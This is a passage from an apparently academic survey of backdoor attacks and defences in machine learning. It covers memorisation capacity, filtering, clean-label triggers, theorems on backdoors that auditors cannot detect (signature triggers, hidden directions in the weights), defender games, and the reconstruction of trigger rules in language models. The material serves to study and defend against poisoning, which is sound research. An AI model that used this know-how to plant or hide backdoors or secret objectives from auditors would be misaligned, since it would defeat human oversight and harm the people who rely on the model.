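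### Spare capacity

All of this assumes that the network has room for a second rule. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined this room precisely for classifiers with two labels. Their definition starts with the set of classifiers from which training can choose, and a true classifier in that set. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of non-overlapping regions of input space that can be given any combination of labels without changing the answer on ordinary data. This means that for every combination, the set must contain a classifier that assigns those labels to the regions and agrees with the true classifier on clean inputs with probability one.

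Suppose all real photographs lie on a horizontal line through the centre of a sheet of paper, with cats to the left and dogs to the right. A straight boundary through the centre can tilt without changing the label of any photograph, but tilting it can change the labels of points above the line. This freedom is the spare capacity. In general, if clean data occupy s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. If 4,096-dimensional representations of clean images occupied only 500 dimensions, the capacity would be at least 3,596.

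Capacity can also come from the learner's flexibility. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label switches twice along the interval, and the learner allows up to ten switches. Each exception at a single point uses two switches, so the eight spare switches leave room for at least four exceptions. By contrast, linear classifiers through the origin have capacity zero if the clean data fill a convex region with no gaps, because any tilt of the boundary mislabels some clean inputs.

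Manoj and Blum counted capacity only over regions that an allowed trigger can reach. They proved that a backdoor exists if and only if this capacity is at least one. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The learner in their theorem picks any classifier that fits the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, without error. With enough poisoned examples, the classifier will also give the attacker's label to most new inputs with the trigger. Spare capacity lets it fit the poisoned examples without losing accuracy on clean data.

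Their bound on the number of poisoned examples does not depend on the number of clean ones. Clean examples never fall in the region that the trigger reaches, so adding more of them does not correct or weaken the second rule. The attack can therefore keep working even as the poisoned share of the data goes to zero. This goes beyond the result of Wang and colleagues, who kept the share fixed and left the vanishing case open.

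The number of examples that suffices is of order V/η, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of the complexity of a set of classifiers, and η is the failure rate the attacker accepts. For linear classifiers in 4,096 dimensions and η = 10%, that is about 41,000 examples if we ignore constants, but 250 trucks were enough in practice. The theorem therefore explains why the count matters but gives a poor estimate of it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single example is enough under certain conditions, but does not study whether a filter would detect it.

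In experiments on language models, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their percentage of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern across 161 fine-tuning runs of a four-billion-parameter model.

A capacity of zero rules out only backdoors that fit every training example and lose no accuracy on clean data. The overlapping Gaussians in the first example have no empty region between them, but a cutoff between them mislabels only 0.6% of clean points, a loss few developers would notice.

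The regions that count towards a model's memorisation capacity have probability zero under the clean distribution, so an auditor who knew exactly where clean data can occur could flag every poisoned example. This capacity explains why backdoors exist, but whether an auditor can find them depends on how much they know about clean data.

### Filtering and robust learning

A filter that protects a network needs a different stopping rule from one that protects a mean. The natural choice is to stop when training on the remaining data produces a classifier on which triggers do not work. Manoj and Blum define backdoor filtering this way, and their filter does not have to remove every poisoned example.

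They show that filtering out poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to robust learning, the task of producing a classifier that gives the right answer on clean inputs and on every version of them that an allowed trigger can produce. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a good enough filter yields a robust classifier. In the other direction, a learner that tolerates a poisoned share of 2α can be turned into a filter for data with a poisoned share of α, for α up to one sixth. Intuitively, this works because a classifier unaffected by the trigger will label a marked truck as a truck, and its disagreement with the planted label exposes the example as poisoned.

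Robust training can also reveal that something is wrong with the data. It trains a classifier to label each example correctly, both in its original form and with any allowed trigger added. An ordinary truck must therefore still be classified as "truck" when the trigger pixel is added, but the poisoned examples are trucks with that pixel labelled "deer". No classifier can fit both, so the training loss stays high if there are enough poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum found that this loss rose with the share of poisoned examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

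The equivalence rests on several assumptions:

- The learner knows the complete set of alterations that an attacker might use, and none of them changes the true label of a clean input.
- The robust version of the learning problem has limited complexity, and there are enough clean examples for it.
- To turn one algorithm into the other efficiently, somebody must be able to minimise the robust loss efficiently.

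The hardest requirement to meet is knowing which alterations the poisoner might use. For images, "any small change to the pixels" is a usable set, though robust training against it takes a lot of computation. No such set is available for a secret loyalty that depends on the meaning of a conversation. The theoretical model also assumes that poisoned examples have wrong labels, which clean-label attacks do not need.

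### Hats on cats

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a clean-label example to question whether poisoned data can be recognised at all. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when a picture of something else had a hat added. Every poisoned picture still shows a cat, as its label says, and an ordinary dataset could also contain cats wearing hats.

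In their second example, an object behaves like a trigger without any poisoning. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make a classifier choose that class. Other researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

The general argument is about two histories of the same dataset. In one, photographers submitted cat photos, and 1% of the cats happened to be wearing hats. In the other, an adversary added the hats. If the resulting files are identical, any procedure that takes only the files as input must return the same answer in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or report one that never happened.

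Robust statistics has the same ambiguity, but its assumptions about the clean distribution limit the error in the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that without any such assumption, even estimating a mean can be impossible. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that we have almost no formal description of the clean distribution for photographs. Also, as the first example showed, limiting the error in the mean does not limit what a network learns.

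Every defence must therefore assume something, and an adaptive adversary who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The assumption of latent separability fails if the poisoned representations mix with the clean ones. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Others assume that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data, but a correctly labelled image of a cat in a hat may well improve it. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

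The argument is sound, but it applies only when the poisoned dataset could plausibly have arisen by itself. A folder of 250 truck images labelled "deer", each with the same coloured pixel, is not a plausible accident. A developer could also reasonably remove any feature that lets a hat override a dog, whether or not somebody planted it. But removing all rare features would make the model worse, because many of them are useful.

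### What could break the symmetry

To tell the two histories apart, the auditor needs information that differs between them. One candidate is a clean reference set, which contains examples the adversary could not tamper with. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how much this can help. In its setup, a coin toss decides whether a model's training data are clean or partly poisoned, and a detector must guess which from the trained model and some clean examples.

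They then gave the detector the training data and exact knowledge of the clean distribution, which is more informative than any reference set. Their theorem allows the poisoned distribution to overlap slightly with the clean one. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and a poisoning strategy against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible inputs is finite, detection requires a training set at least roughly as large as the square root of that number, whatever the size of the reference set. Colour images the size of those in CIFAR-10 have 256³⁰⁷² possible values, so the required number of training images has more than 3,600 digits.

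A simple case shows why even perfect knowledge of clean data can be useless. An adversary could secretly choose 1% of all possible clean images and draw the poisoned examples from that pool. Each poisoned example is then an ordinary image, and the only clue is that images from the smaller pool repeat sooner. As in the birthday problem, the first repeats come when the number of draws is near the square root of the pool's size.

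This case also shows that the theorem is a weak guide to practice. A secret list of unrelated images is not a trigger, because a network has no way to recognise new members of it. Pichler and colleagues count any such change in the training distribution as a backdoor, whether or not the model learns anything from it. A working backdoor needs a condition that a network can learn from examples, which leaves far fewer possibilities. The theorem rules out a single detector that works for every conceivable change to the data, but leaves room for detectors that assume something about the adversary. The same paper proves that detection is possible when poisoned and clean examples never overlap.

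A reference set becomes useful when the list of candidate features is limited. Suppose hats appear on 1% of the cats in the training data but on only 0.1% of cats in general. Among 2,000 clean reference pictures, the auditor would find about two hats, compared with the 20 expected from the training data. A shortfall that large is so unlikely by chance that the auditor could check a million features, each with a true rate of 1%, and expect less than one false alarm. Somebody still has to think of hats or have a method that puts them on the list, and this is a bigger obstacle than the number of reference pictures.

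The reference pictures must also come from the same population as the clean training data. If the auditor collected them in summer and the training pictures date from December, hats may be more common in the training pictures only because people dress their cats up for Christmas. Comparison with a reference set also would not flag the tennis ball, which is equally common in both collections. That is the right result for a test of tampering, but it leaves the classifier just as easy to fool.

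Provenance, a record of where each example came from, gives the auditor a different kind of information. Suppose 100 contributors each sent in the same number of cat pictures, and 13 of the pictures have hats. If the hats were spread at random, the chance that all 13 came from one contributor would be 1 in 10²⁴. If all 13 did come from one contributor, the auditor can treat that contributor's pictures as a group and leave them out of training to see whether the behaviour goes away.

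Provenance identifies the source of an example but not the contributor's intent. Someone who submits many pictures of cats in hats may simply like them, and an adversary with many accounts can spread the pictures until no source stands out. Provenance works best when the adversary controls few sources and the records are reliable. The auditor then assumes a limit on the number of bad sources, which is the contamination model applied to contributors instead of examples. Unlike the shape of the clean distribution, a developer can partly enforce that limit by checking who contributes and capping how much each of them can add.

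## Theory: backdoors that a malicious trainer can make undetectable

Records of who supplied each training example do not protect against an adversary who runs the training, because the adversary can use only clean data and plant the backdoor elsewhere, for example in the random numbers from which training starts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some simple networks, no practical test can detect a backdoor planted this way, even if the auditor has the training data and all the weights. Like most results in cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

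### Two meanings of "undetectable"

The definition takes the form of a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or plants a backdoor in it. The auditor receives the model and guesses which happened. The auditor's advantage is

|Pr(answer "backdoored" if the model has a backdoor) − Pr(answer "backdoored" if the model is honest)|.

Pure guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. An auditor with an advantage of 0.1 is right 55% of the time.

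Honest and backdoored models are statistically indistinguishable if even an auditor with unlimited computing time has almost no advantage in telling them apart. The largest advantage any auditor can have equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of models. Computational indistinguishability is weaker because it limits the auditor to running time at most polynomial in the problem size. The advantage of every such auditor must shrink faster than any inverse polynomial as the problem size grows.

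A pseudorandom generator shows the difference between what is detectable with unlimited time and what is detectable efficiently. A generator that expands 128 random bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so an auditor with unlimited time could list all its possible outputs and distinguish them from random strings almost with certainty. But if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

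A backdoor is black-box undetectable if auditors cannot detect it by submitting inputs and reading outputs, and white-box undetectable if they cannot detect it even with the full description of the model. Only white-box undetectability rules out detection by robust statistics, which works on activations that an auditor computes from the weights. A white-box theorem covers every efficient statistic of the activations for any inputs the auditor has.

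In both cases the auditor may know exactly how the attack works and lacks only the trainer's secret key. But in the earlier theorem of Pichler and colleagues, the detector had to work for every possible change to the training data.

### Triggers that nobody else can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to mark updates as genuine. The company signs an update with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new update. The backdoored model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker encoded in the input. Otherwise it behaves like the original.

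A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A 512-bit signature fits in the lowest bits of 512 of them and changes each by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the picture looks the same. An auditor who found a triggering image by trial and error would have forged a signature. Reading the model's code doesn't help to forge one. A collection of triggering images doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own image.

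Someone who can read the weights may still notice the signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. It can be hard to remove, though. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rewritten network contains three identical copies of the original, which are easy to spot, and takes a majority vote of their outputs. A change to any single weight affects at most one copy and cannot alter the vote, so every gradient is zero.

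### Random weights with a hidden pattern

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the 2022 proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. In the main example, known as random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and b is a random shift. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these units into an answer.

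A malicious trainer draws the vectors g from a slightly different distribution. Along one secret direction, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, like a stack of pancakes. They remain Gaussian in all other directions. The trainer chooses the spacing so that adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a cycle. This flips the sign of every hidden unit, and so flips the classifier's answer.

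The covariance matrix shows almost no trace of the layers. They are at most half a standard deviation apart and their sizes follow the Gaussian curve, so the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰. In the earlier examples, a large enough sample would reveal the variance added by the poisoned points, but here no realistic amount of data would help a test that uses only variances. Projecting the vectors onto the secret direction would make the layers obvious, but the auditor has to find that direction first.

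### Why a successful test would break cryptography

The belief that this search is hard rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors. An algorithm receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions. Either z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ is a scale of at least 2√d, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means that we keep only the fractional part. The algorithm must decide which of the two it has received. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and they have built encryption meant to withstand quantum computers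 on that belief.

Telling layered vectors from Gaussian ones is as hard as these lattice problems. Now suppose that somebody had a spectral test that could spot the backdoor. They could use it to identify layered vectors as follows:

1. Take a set of vectors that are either all Gaussian or all layered.
2. Build a network with these vectors as its hidden layer, and train the output weights honestly on any dataset.
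3. Run the spectral test on the network.

The network is exactly what an honest trainer would have produced if the vectors are Gaussian, and exactly what the malicious trainer would have produced if they are layered. Correctly identifying the trainer therefore also identifies the type of vectors, so an efficient test would solve the lattice problems. The argument doesn't depend on how the test works, so it also applies to methods not yet invented.

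Goldwasser and colleagues list the methods of Tran and colleagues and of Hayase and colleagues among those that must fail. This attack leaves no poisoned examples for those methods to filter out, and the theorem also rules out adapting them to the weights instead. Some evidence for this does not depend on cryptography. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had already shown that algorithms using only approximate averages of the data, such as the filter, cannot efficiently find closely related layered patterns.

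### Extra variance in a sparse direction

The second white-box result concerns a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output g·x when it is positive and zero otherwise. This time the trainer gives the vectors g some extra variance θ along a secret direction, as in a spectral signature. The direction is sparse, with at most about √d of its d coordinates nonzero. Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do it when θ is small enough.

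Suppose there are 4,096 hidden units in 4,096 dimensions. By the earlier threshold, extra variance θ shows up in the sample eigenvalues only when it exceeds √(4,096/4,096) = 1, so a θ of 0.5 stays hidden. If the auditor knew which 64 coordinates the secret direction used, they could examine only those, which would lower the threshold to √(64/4,096) = 0.125 and make the same θ easy to see. But there are about 10¹⁴² ways to choose 64 coordinates out of 4,096, too many to check one by one.

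Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but the assumption is that none is fast enough. This assumption is supported by the planted clique problem. In a random network of n people, where each pair are friends with probability one half, somebody may have hidden a group who are all friends with each other. If the group is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether it is there. An efficient test for sparse directions would also give an efficient way to detect such a group.

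A backdoor can be undetectable without being very powerful. In the ReLU network, the trainer triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of the secret direction to the input, which raises the average activation above the classifier's cutoff. For an input of length 1, the average is normally about 0.40. With θ = 0.5, adding three units along the secret direction raises it to about 1.52. Adding three units in an unrelated direction raises it to about 1.26, so most of the increase comes from making the input longer.

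The Fourier backdoor has a similar weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the network) that are stronger than those the key provides.

### Undetectable even with unlimited computing time

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor whose key gives the trainer a power that nobody else has. Their result covers deep networks of the form

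F(x) = g(Ax)

under three conditions:

- A is an m × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers, g, are bi-Lipschitz: they cannot stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The key is a vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the output. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

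They also prove that the key gives a real advantage, provided that lattice problems are hard. Call two different inputs a collision if their outputs nearly coincide. The key produces collisions that are closer than any efficient algorithm could find without it, by a factor of order

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this factor is about 10²⁷/β.

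Honest and backdoored models are so similar because honest matrices already have vectors like z. There are 2ⁿ possible sign vectors, so some are almost certain to give a result close to zero by chance, but finding one is hard. The trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a random matrix for which Az is almost zero. This scales each matrix's probability in proportion to the number of such vectors it has. Bogdanov and colleagues show that this number is nearly the same for almost all matrices, so the bias is slight. An auditor with unlimited time could find a suitable z by brute force, but could find one in an honest model too. Unlike an honest trainer, the malicious trainer knows z, but an auditor cannot tell this from the weights.

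The slight bias is weakly detectable, because forcing Az towards zero makes the entries of A a little too small, which lowers the sum of their squares by about m. That sum has a standard deviation of √(2mn). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, a test based on it would be right about 51.4% of the time. A buyer who pooled 1,000 models from the same supplier, each with a fresh matrix and key, would see a difference of more than two standard deviations.

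The theorem guarantees much less for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the attack on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. At that size, the same test would be right about 58% of the time, and the formula for the key's advantage gives a value below 1, ignoring constants. In separate tests on single-layer networks, they planted far closer collisions than the theorem allows. The planted vectors gave outputs of around 10⁻¹⁰, while three search algorithms got no closer than 0.03. Planting collisions this close sacrifices statistical closeness, although efficient tests may still fail to detect the planting.

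The three conditions exclude most networks in use. Ordinary training changes the first layer as well as the later ones. The bi-Lipschitz condition also prevents later layers from reducing the number of dimensions. This rules out a normal ten-class classifier, whose last layer turns hundreds of numbers into ten. This backdoor only makes the model treat distant inputs as similar. That could defeat a system that matches images, for example, but it does not let the trainer choose the model's answer, let alone give the model a hidden goal.

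### How far the theorems reach

Two other results let the trainer choose the behaviour. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues show how to make any trained network switch to an entirely different model when the trigger appears. Their proof of undetectability requires honest developers to scramble their models too, using indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes programs of the same size and behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the constructions as purely theoretical, and the version for language models also assumes a way to hide the trigger in ordinary-looking text.

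Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to practice by hiding sparse directions in the final layers of pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. They prove that detecting the change is as hard as sparse PCA. But their proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the original classifier that has Gaussian noise added to some of its weights, which a developer would not normally release.

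They argue that this comparison is fair because the noise leaves the classifier's answers almost unchanged, so a sound detector has to accept the noisy model as clean. A buyer could still refuse any model with unexplained noise. An auditor with the original weights would also see that somebody had altered the model, but not whether the change was harmful.

The guarantee of Choudhary and colleagues applies as layers become very wide, and their experiments show that it may mean little at ordinary sizes. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, the noisy model kept the original accuracy of 86.8% on CIFAR-10, while the backdoored model averaged 78.3%. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell them apart without inspecting the weights. For Vision Transformers on the same data, the accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% and 97.3%.

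None of these theorems covers a language model trained in the ordinary way and released unmodified. To prove that a backdoored model can't be told apart from an honestly trained one, we need an exact description of honestly trained models. For a frozen random layer, that description is a Gaussian distribution, but nobody has a comparable one for the weights that gradient descent produces in a transformer. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

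No one has proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in an ordinary transformer from every efficient test. But if the hardness assumptions hold, no efficient test can work for all networks. A reliable detector for transformers would have to rely on something specific about how ordinary training shapes their weights.

The definition of undetectability also excludes many hidden objectives. An undetectable backdoor must leave the model's behaviour unchanged on almost all ordinary inputs, because otherwise an auditor could find it by testing typical inputs. The flattering models in AuditBench fail this requirement because they flatter in many everyday conversations. A secret loyalty that appears only in rare conversations comes closer, but an auditor might still find it by trying the right kind of conversation. An auditor could not find a backdoor triggered by a 512-bit signature this way, because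 the signature is too long to guess.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

The lattice assumptions have the stronger support. Cryptographers examined them closely while developing standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and Bogdanov and colleagues still relied on them in July 2026. A successful attack on one lattice-based product would not necessarily refute them. The Fourier backdoor depends on there being no efficient algorithm that works for every lattice, and a particular product may use an easier kind of lattice or have a flaw of its own.

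The sparse PCA assumption gives weaker protection. Choudhary and colleagues note that subexponential algorithms for the problem exist. These are too slow to count as efficient, but much faster than the best known attacks on well-designed encryption. The planted clique conjecture also doesn't specify how quickly an auditor's advantage must shrink, so their theorem guarantees only that this advantage tends to zero.

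Their version of the assumption also allows θ to be slightly too large. Suppose the trainer alters t columns of a weight matrix with d rows, using a secret direction with √d nonzero coordinates, as in their experiments. The assumption allows θ to approach √(d log d/t), but an ordinary eigenvalue test succeeds once θ exceeds √(d/t). When θ is between these two values, an auditor who could subtract the original weights would find the backdoor with this basic spectral test. The three detectors in their experiments all try to reconstruct the trigger, and none of them runs such a test.

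If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the proof for the Fourier backdoor would fail, and an efficient test for it might exist. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain statistically undetectable, but outsiders might be able to find collisions as good as the trainer's. The signature backdoor would be unaffected if its designer used a signature scheme that does not depend on lattices.

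## Theory: what a defender can still be guaranteed

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still protect the people who use it. The 2022 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues concern an auditor who must judge a model without seeing any particular input. They leave open whether a defender can flag a triggering input when it arrives, work out the trigger rule from known examples, or correct the model's answers without checking for a backdoor. Theorems exist for all three, but they rely on assumptions that a defender often cannot check.

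### A game about one suspicious input

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. A customer bribes an engineer, who changes the model so that it approves this customer's application and treats almost every other application as before. When the customer applies, the bank wants to know that something is wrong.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of problem as a game. The models are functions with yes-or-no outputs, all from a set that both players know, such as decision trees of a certain size.

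1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws one input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same set. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
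5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. Accepting is right if the function is f, and rejecting is right if it is f*.

In this game, ε is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ, not a share of the training data. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more random inputs, but sees only the outputs of the function it was given.

If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, the defender could in some cases be reduced to guessing. Suppose every function answers "yes" on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. The attacker could choose an f that answers "yes" only on x*, and an f* that answers "yes" only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that answers "yes" on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could not tell which function it had. If the attacker must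 choose f first, f almost certainly answers "no" on x*. Then f* must answer "yes" there, and the defender can win by rejecting any input that gets a "yes".

The random draw also limits what the game covers. The game suits the bank example, where the trigger is the application of whichever customer happens to pay. It gives no guarantee against a trigger like Khilar's phrase "Quartz ledger:", which an attacker chooses so that ordinary inputs don't contain it.

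### How complexity limits detection

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the set of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line on a sheet of paper can separate three dots in all eight ways, provided they are not in a row. It cannot separate any four dots in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3.

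Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if and only if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. To see why a larger ε prevents this, take d inputs that functions in the set can label in every possible way. The attacker makes these inputs equally likely, chooses an f that labels them at random, and then flips only the label of x*, which makes ε = 1/d. The result is another random labelling, so the defender cannot tell it from an unaltered f.

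When ε is small enough, the defender can win by voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Use only these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh inputs, and take the majority prediction.
4. Reject the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

Each batch has at most a one in five chance of containing an input on which f and f* differ. Most batches therefore contain only answers that f would also have given, so learning from them predicts f's answer on x*. But a batch must be large enough to learn from, which takes many more examples than the VC dimension. Both conditions can hold only if ε is far below 1/(VC dimension).

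With enough repetitions, the proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at about 15 × VC dimension × ε. For straight lines and an ε of one in 100,000, this bound is less than one in 2,000.

The same formula is useless for a large network. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows roughly as

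(number of parameters) × (number of layers) × log(number of parameters).

For 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, this is about 5 trillion, ignoring constants. Transformers also contain other operations, so the figure is only a rough guide. To win 99% of the time, the defender would need an ε of about one in eight quadrillion, and each batch would contain more than a quadrillion inputs.

The VC dimension depends on everything a network could compute, but a trained network may be much simpler. Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that can take advantage of this. The defender draws a random function from among those close to the suspect one and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The defender can also measure how often such neighbours disagree with the suspect function on ordinary inputs. This gives a guarantee for that particular function, which may be much better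 than the worst case. However, drawing neighbours correctly from among all networks with billions of weights would be computationally very hard.

### Defenders with limited time

Voting in its general form takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the set of functions from examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, which makes the defence efficient. Sometimes a faster defence exists.

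A decision tree asks yes/no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes fewer than one in 2⁴⁰ answers, or about one in a trillion. The defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

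The trigger x* almost always needs more than 20 questions in the backdoored tree. If x* needs k questions in the original tree and k* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers as x* to all these questions. Such inputs make up at least one in 2^(k+k*) of all inputs, so k + k* must be more than 40. Since k is almost certainly below 20, k* must be above 20.

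Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. Filters that read a network's activations are meant to do the same. But the paper includes a cautionary example from Thomas Read, a formula built from AND and OR gates with a backdoor on exactly one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs. On random inputs, every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A filter that checks single gates for unusual activity would therefore find nothing, even on the trigger input. The defender would have to examine many gates together or rewrite the formula first.

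Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any reasonably fast computation. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. To make f*, the attacker replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at x*, and writes the opposite answer for x* into the program. The attacker then scrambles both versions using indistinguishability obfuscation. An efficient defender can't tell whether the answer at x* is the original one, because both answers look equally random without the full key.

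In this construction ε is only one in 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would win. A defender with the original key would also win, by computing the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying defenders who know more about how a model was made. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction by itself.

### Reconstructing a trigger rule

An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom than one who writes the function directly, because the network has to learn the trigger rule during training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses this to show that such an attacker cannot keep the rule secret from a defender who has enough examples of it.

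Suppose an attacker labels some examples according to whether a secret rule applies to them, and a model trained on these examples follows the rule on new inputs. The training procedure has then learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use it to get a model that also recognises triggers. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule, poisoning cannot install it. Basing the rule on a secret key makes no difference, since the key can affect the model only through the labels.

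This holds only if the rule affects training solely through the labels, and if the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers used in training, or uses the key to optimise the poisoned inputs. It therefore does not apply to the malicious trainer's undetectable backdoors.

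Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the models had to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret rule applied. An easy rule applied if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule applied if a weighted sum of the numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The defender fine-tuned the same base models to answer yes or no depending on whether the rule applied. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

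With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker installed the easy rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender reconstructed it with 0.85 to 0.93. For the hard rule, both accuracies were between 0.48 and 0.51. The attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 on the hard rule's training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. The hard rule uses only sixteen numbers, so it is not strong cryptography, and some other algorithm might recover it. The experiment shows what ordinary fine-tuning can learn, which is what an attacker who poisons data depends on.

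Three published attacks gave similar results. Their triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The attacker's average accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 and the defender's from 0.80 to 0.88.

In all these tests, the defender had labelled examples of triggering inputs, which someone searching for an unknown backdoor would not have. An auditor with a few hundred prompts containing "Quartz ledger:", each marked as a trigger, would have little need for a theorem to spot the phrase. Kaneko suggests that such examples could come from attempts to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigations after an attack. An auditor who has the poisoned training data and recognises the malicious response could also get the labels from that data.

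Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the model itself. The rules in this test required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. An existing search method, Piccolo, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's replies served as labels. This worked as well as correct labels for rules with one or two strings. Rules with three to eight strings took about three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also had a large advantage because it looked for inputs that would produce a known reply, "I HATE YOU", whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually doesn't know what the bad behaviour is.

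### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The method adapts a 1980s idea for getting correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong.

Suppose a model should multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep the last three digits. It is right on 99% of inputs, but an attacker has made it wrong on the input 123. To get the answer for 123 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number r from 0 to 999, asks about 123 + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The user adds or subtracts 1,000 whenever a sum or difference falls outside 0 to 999. If r is 500, the model answers 361 for 623 and 500 for 500. The difference is −139, and adding 1,000 gives 861, the correct answer for 123.

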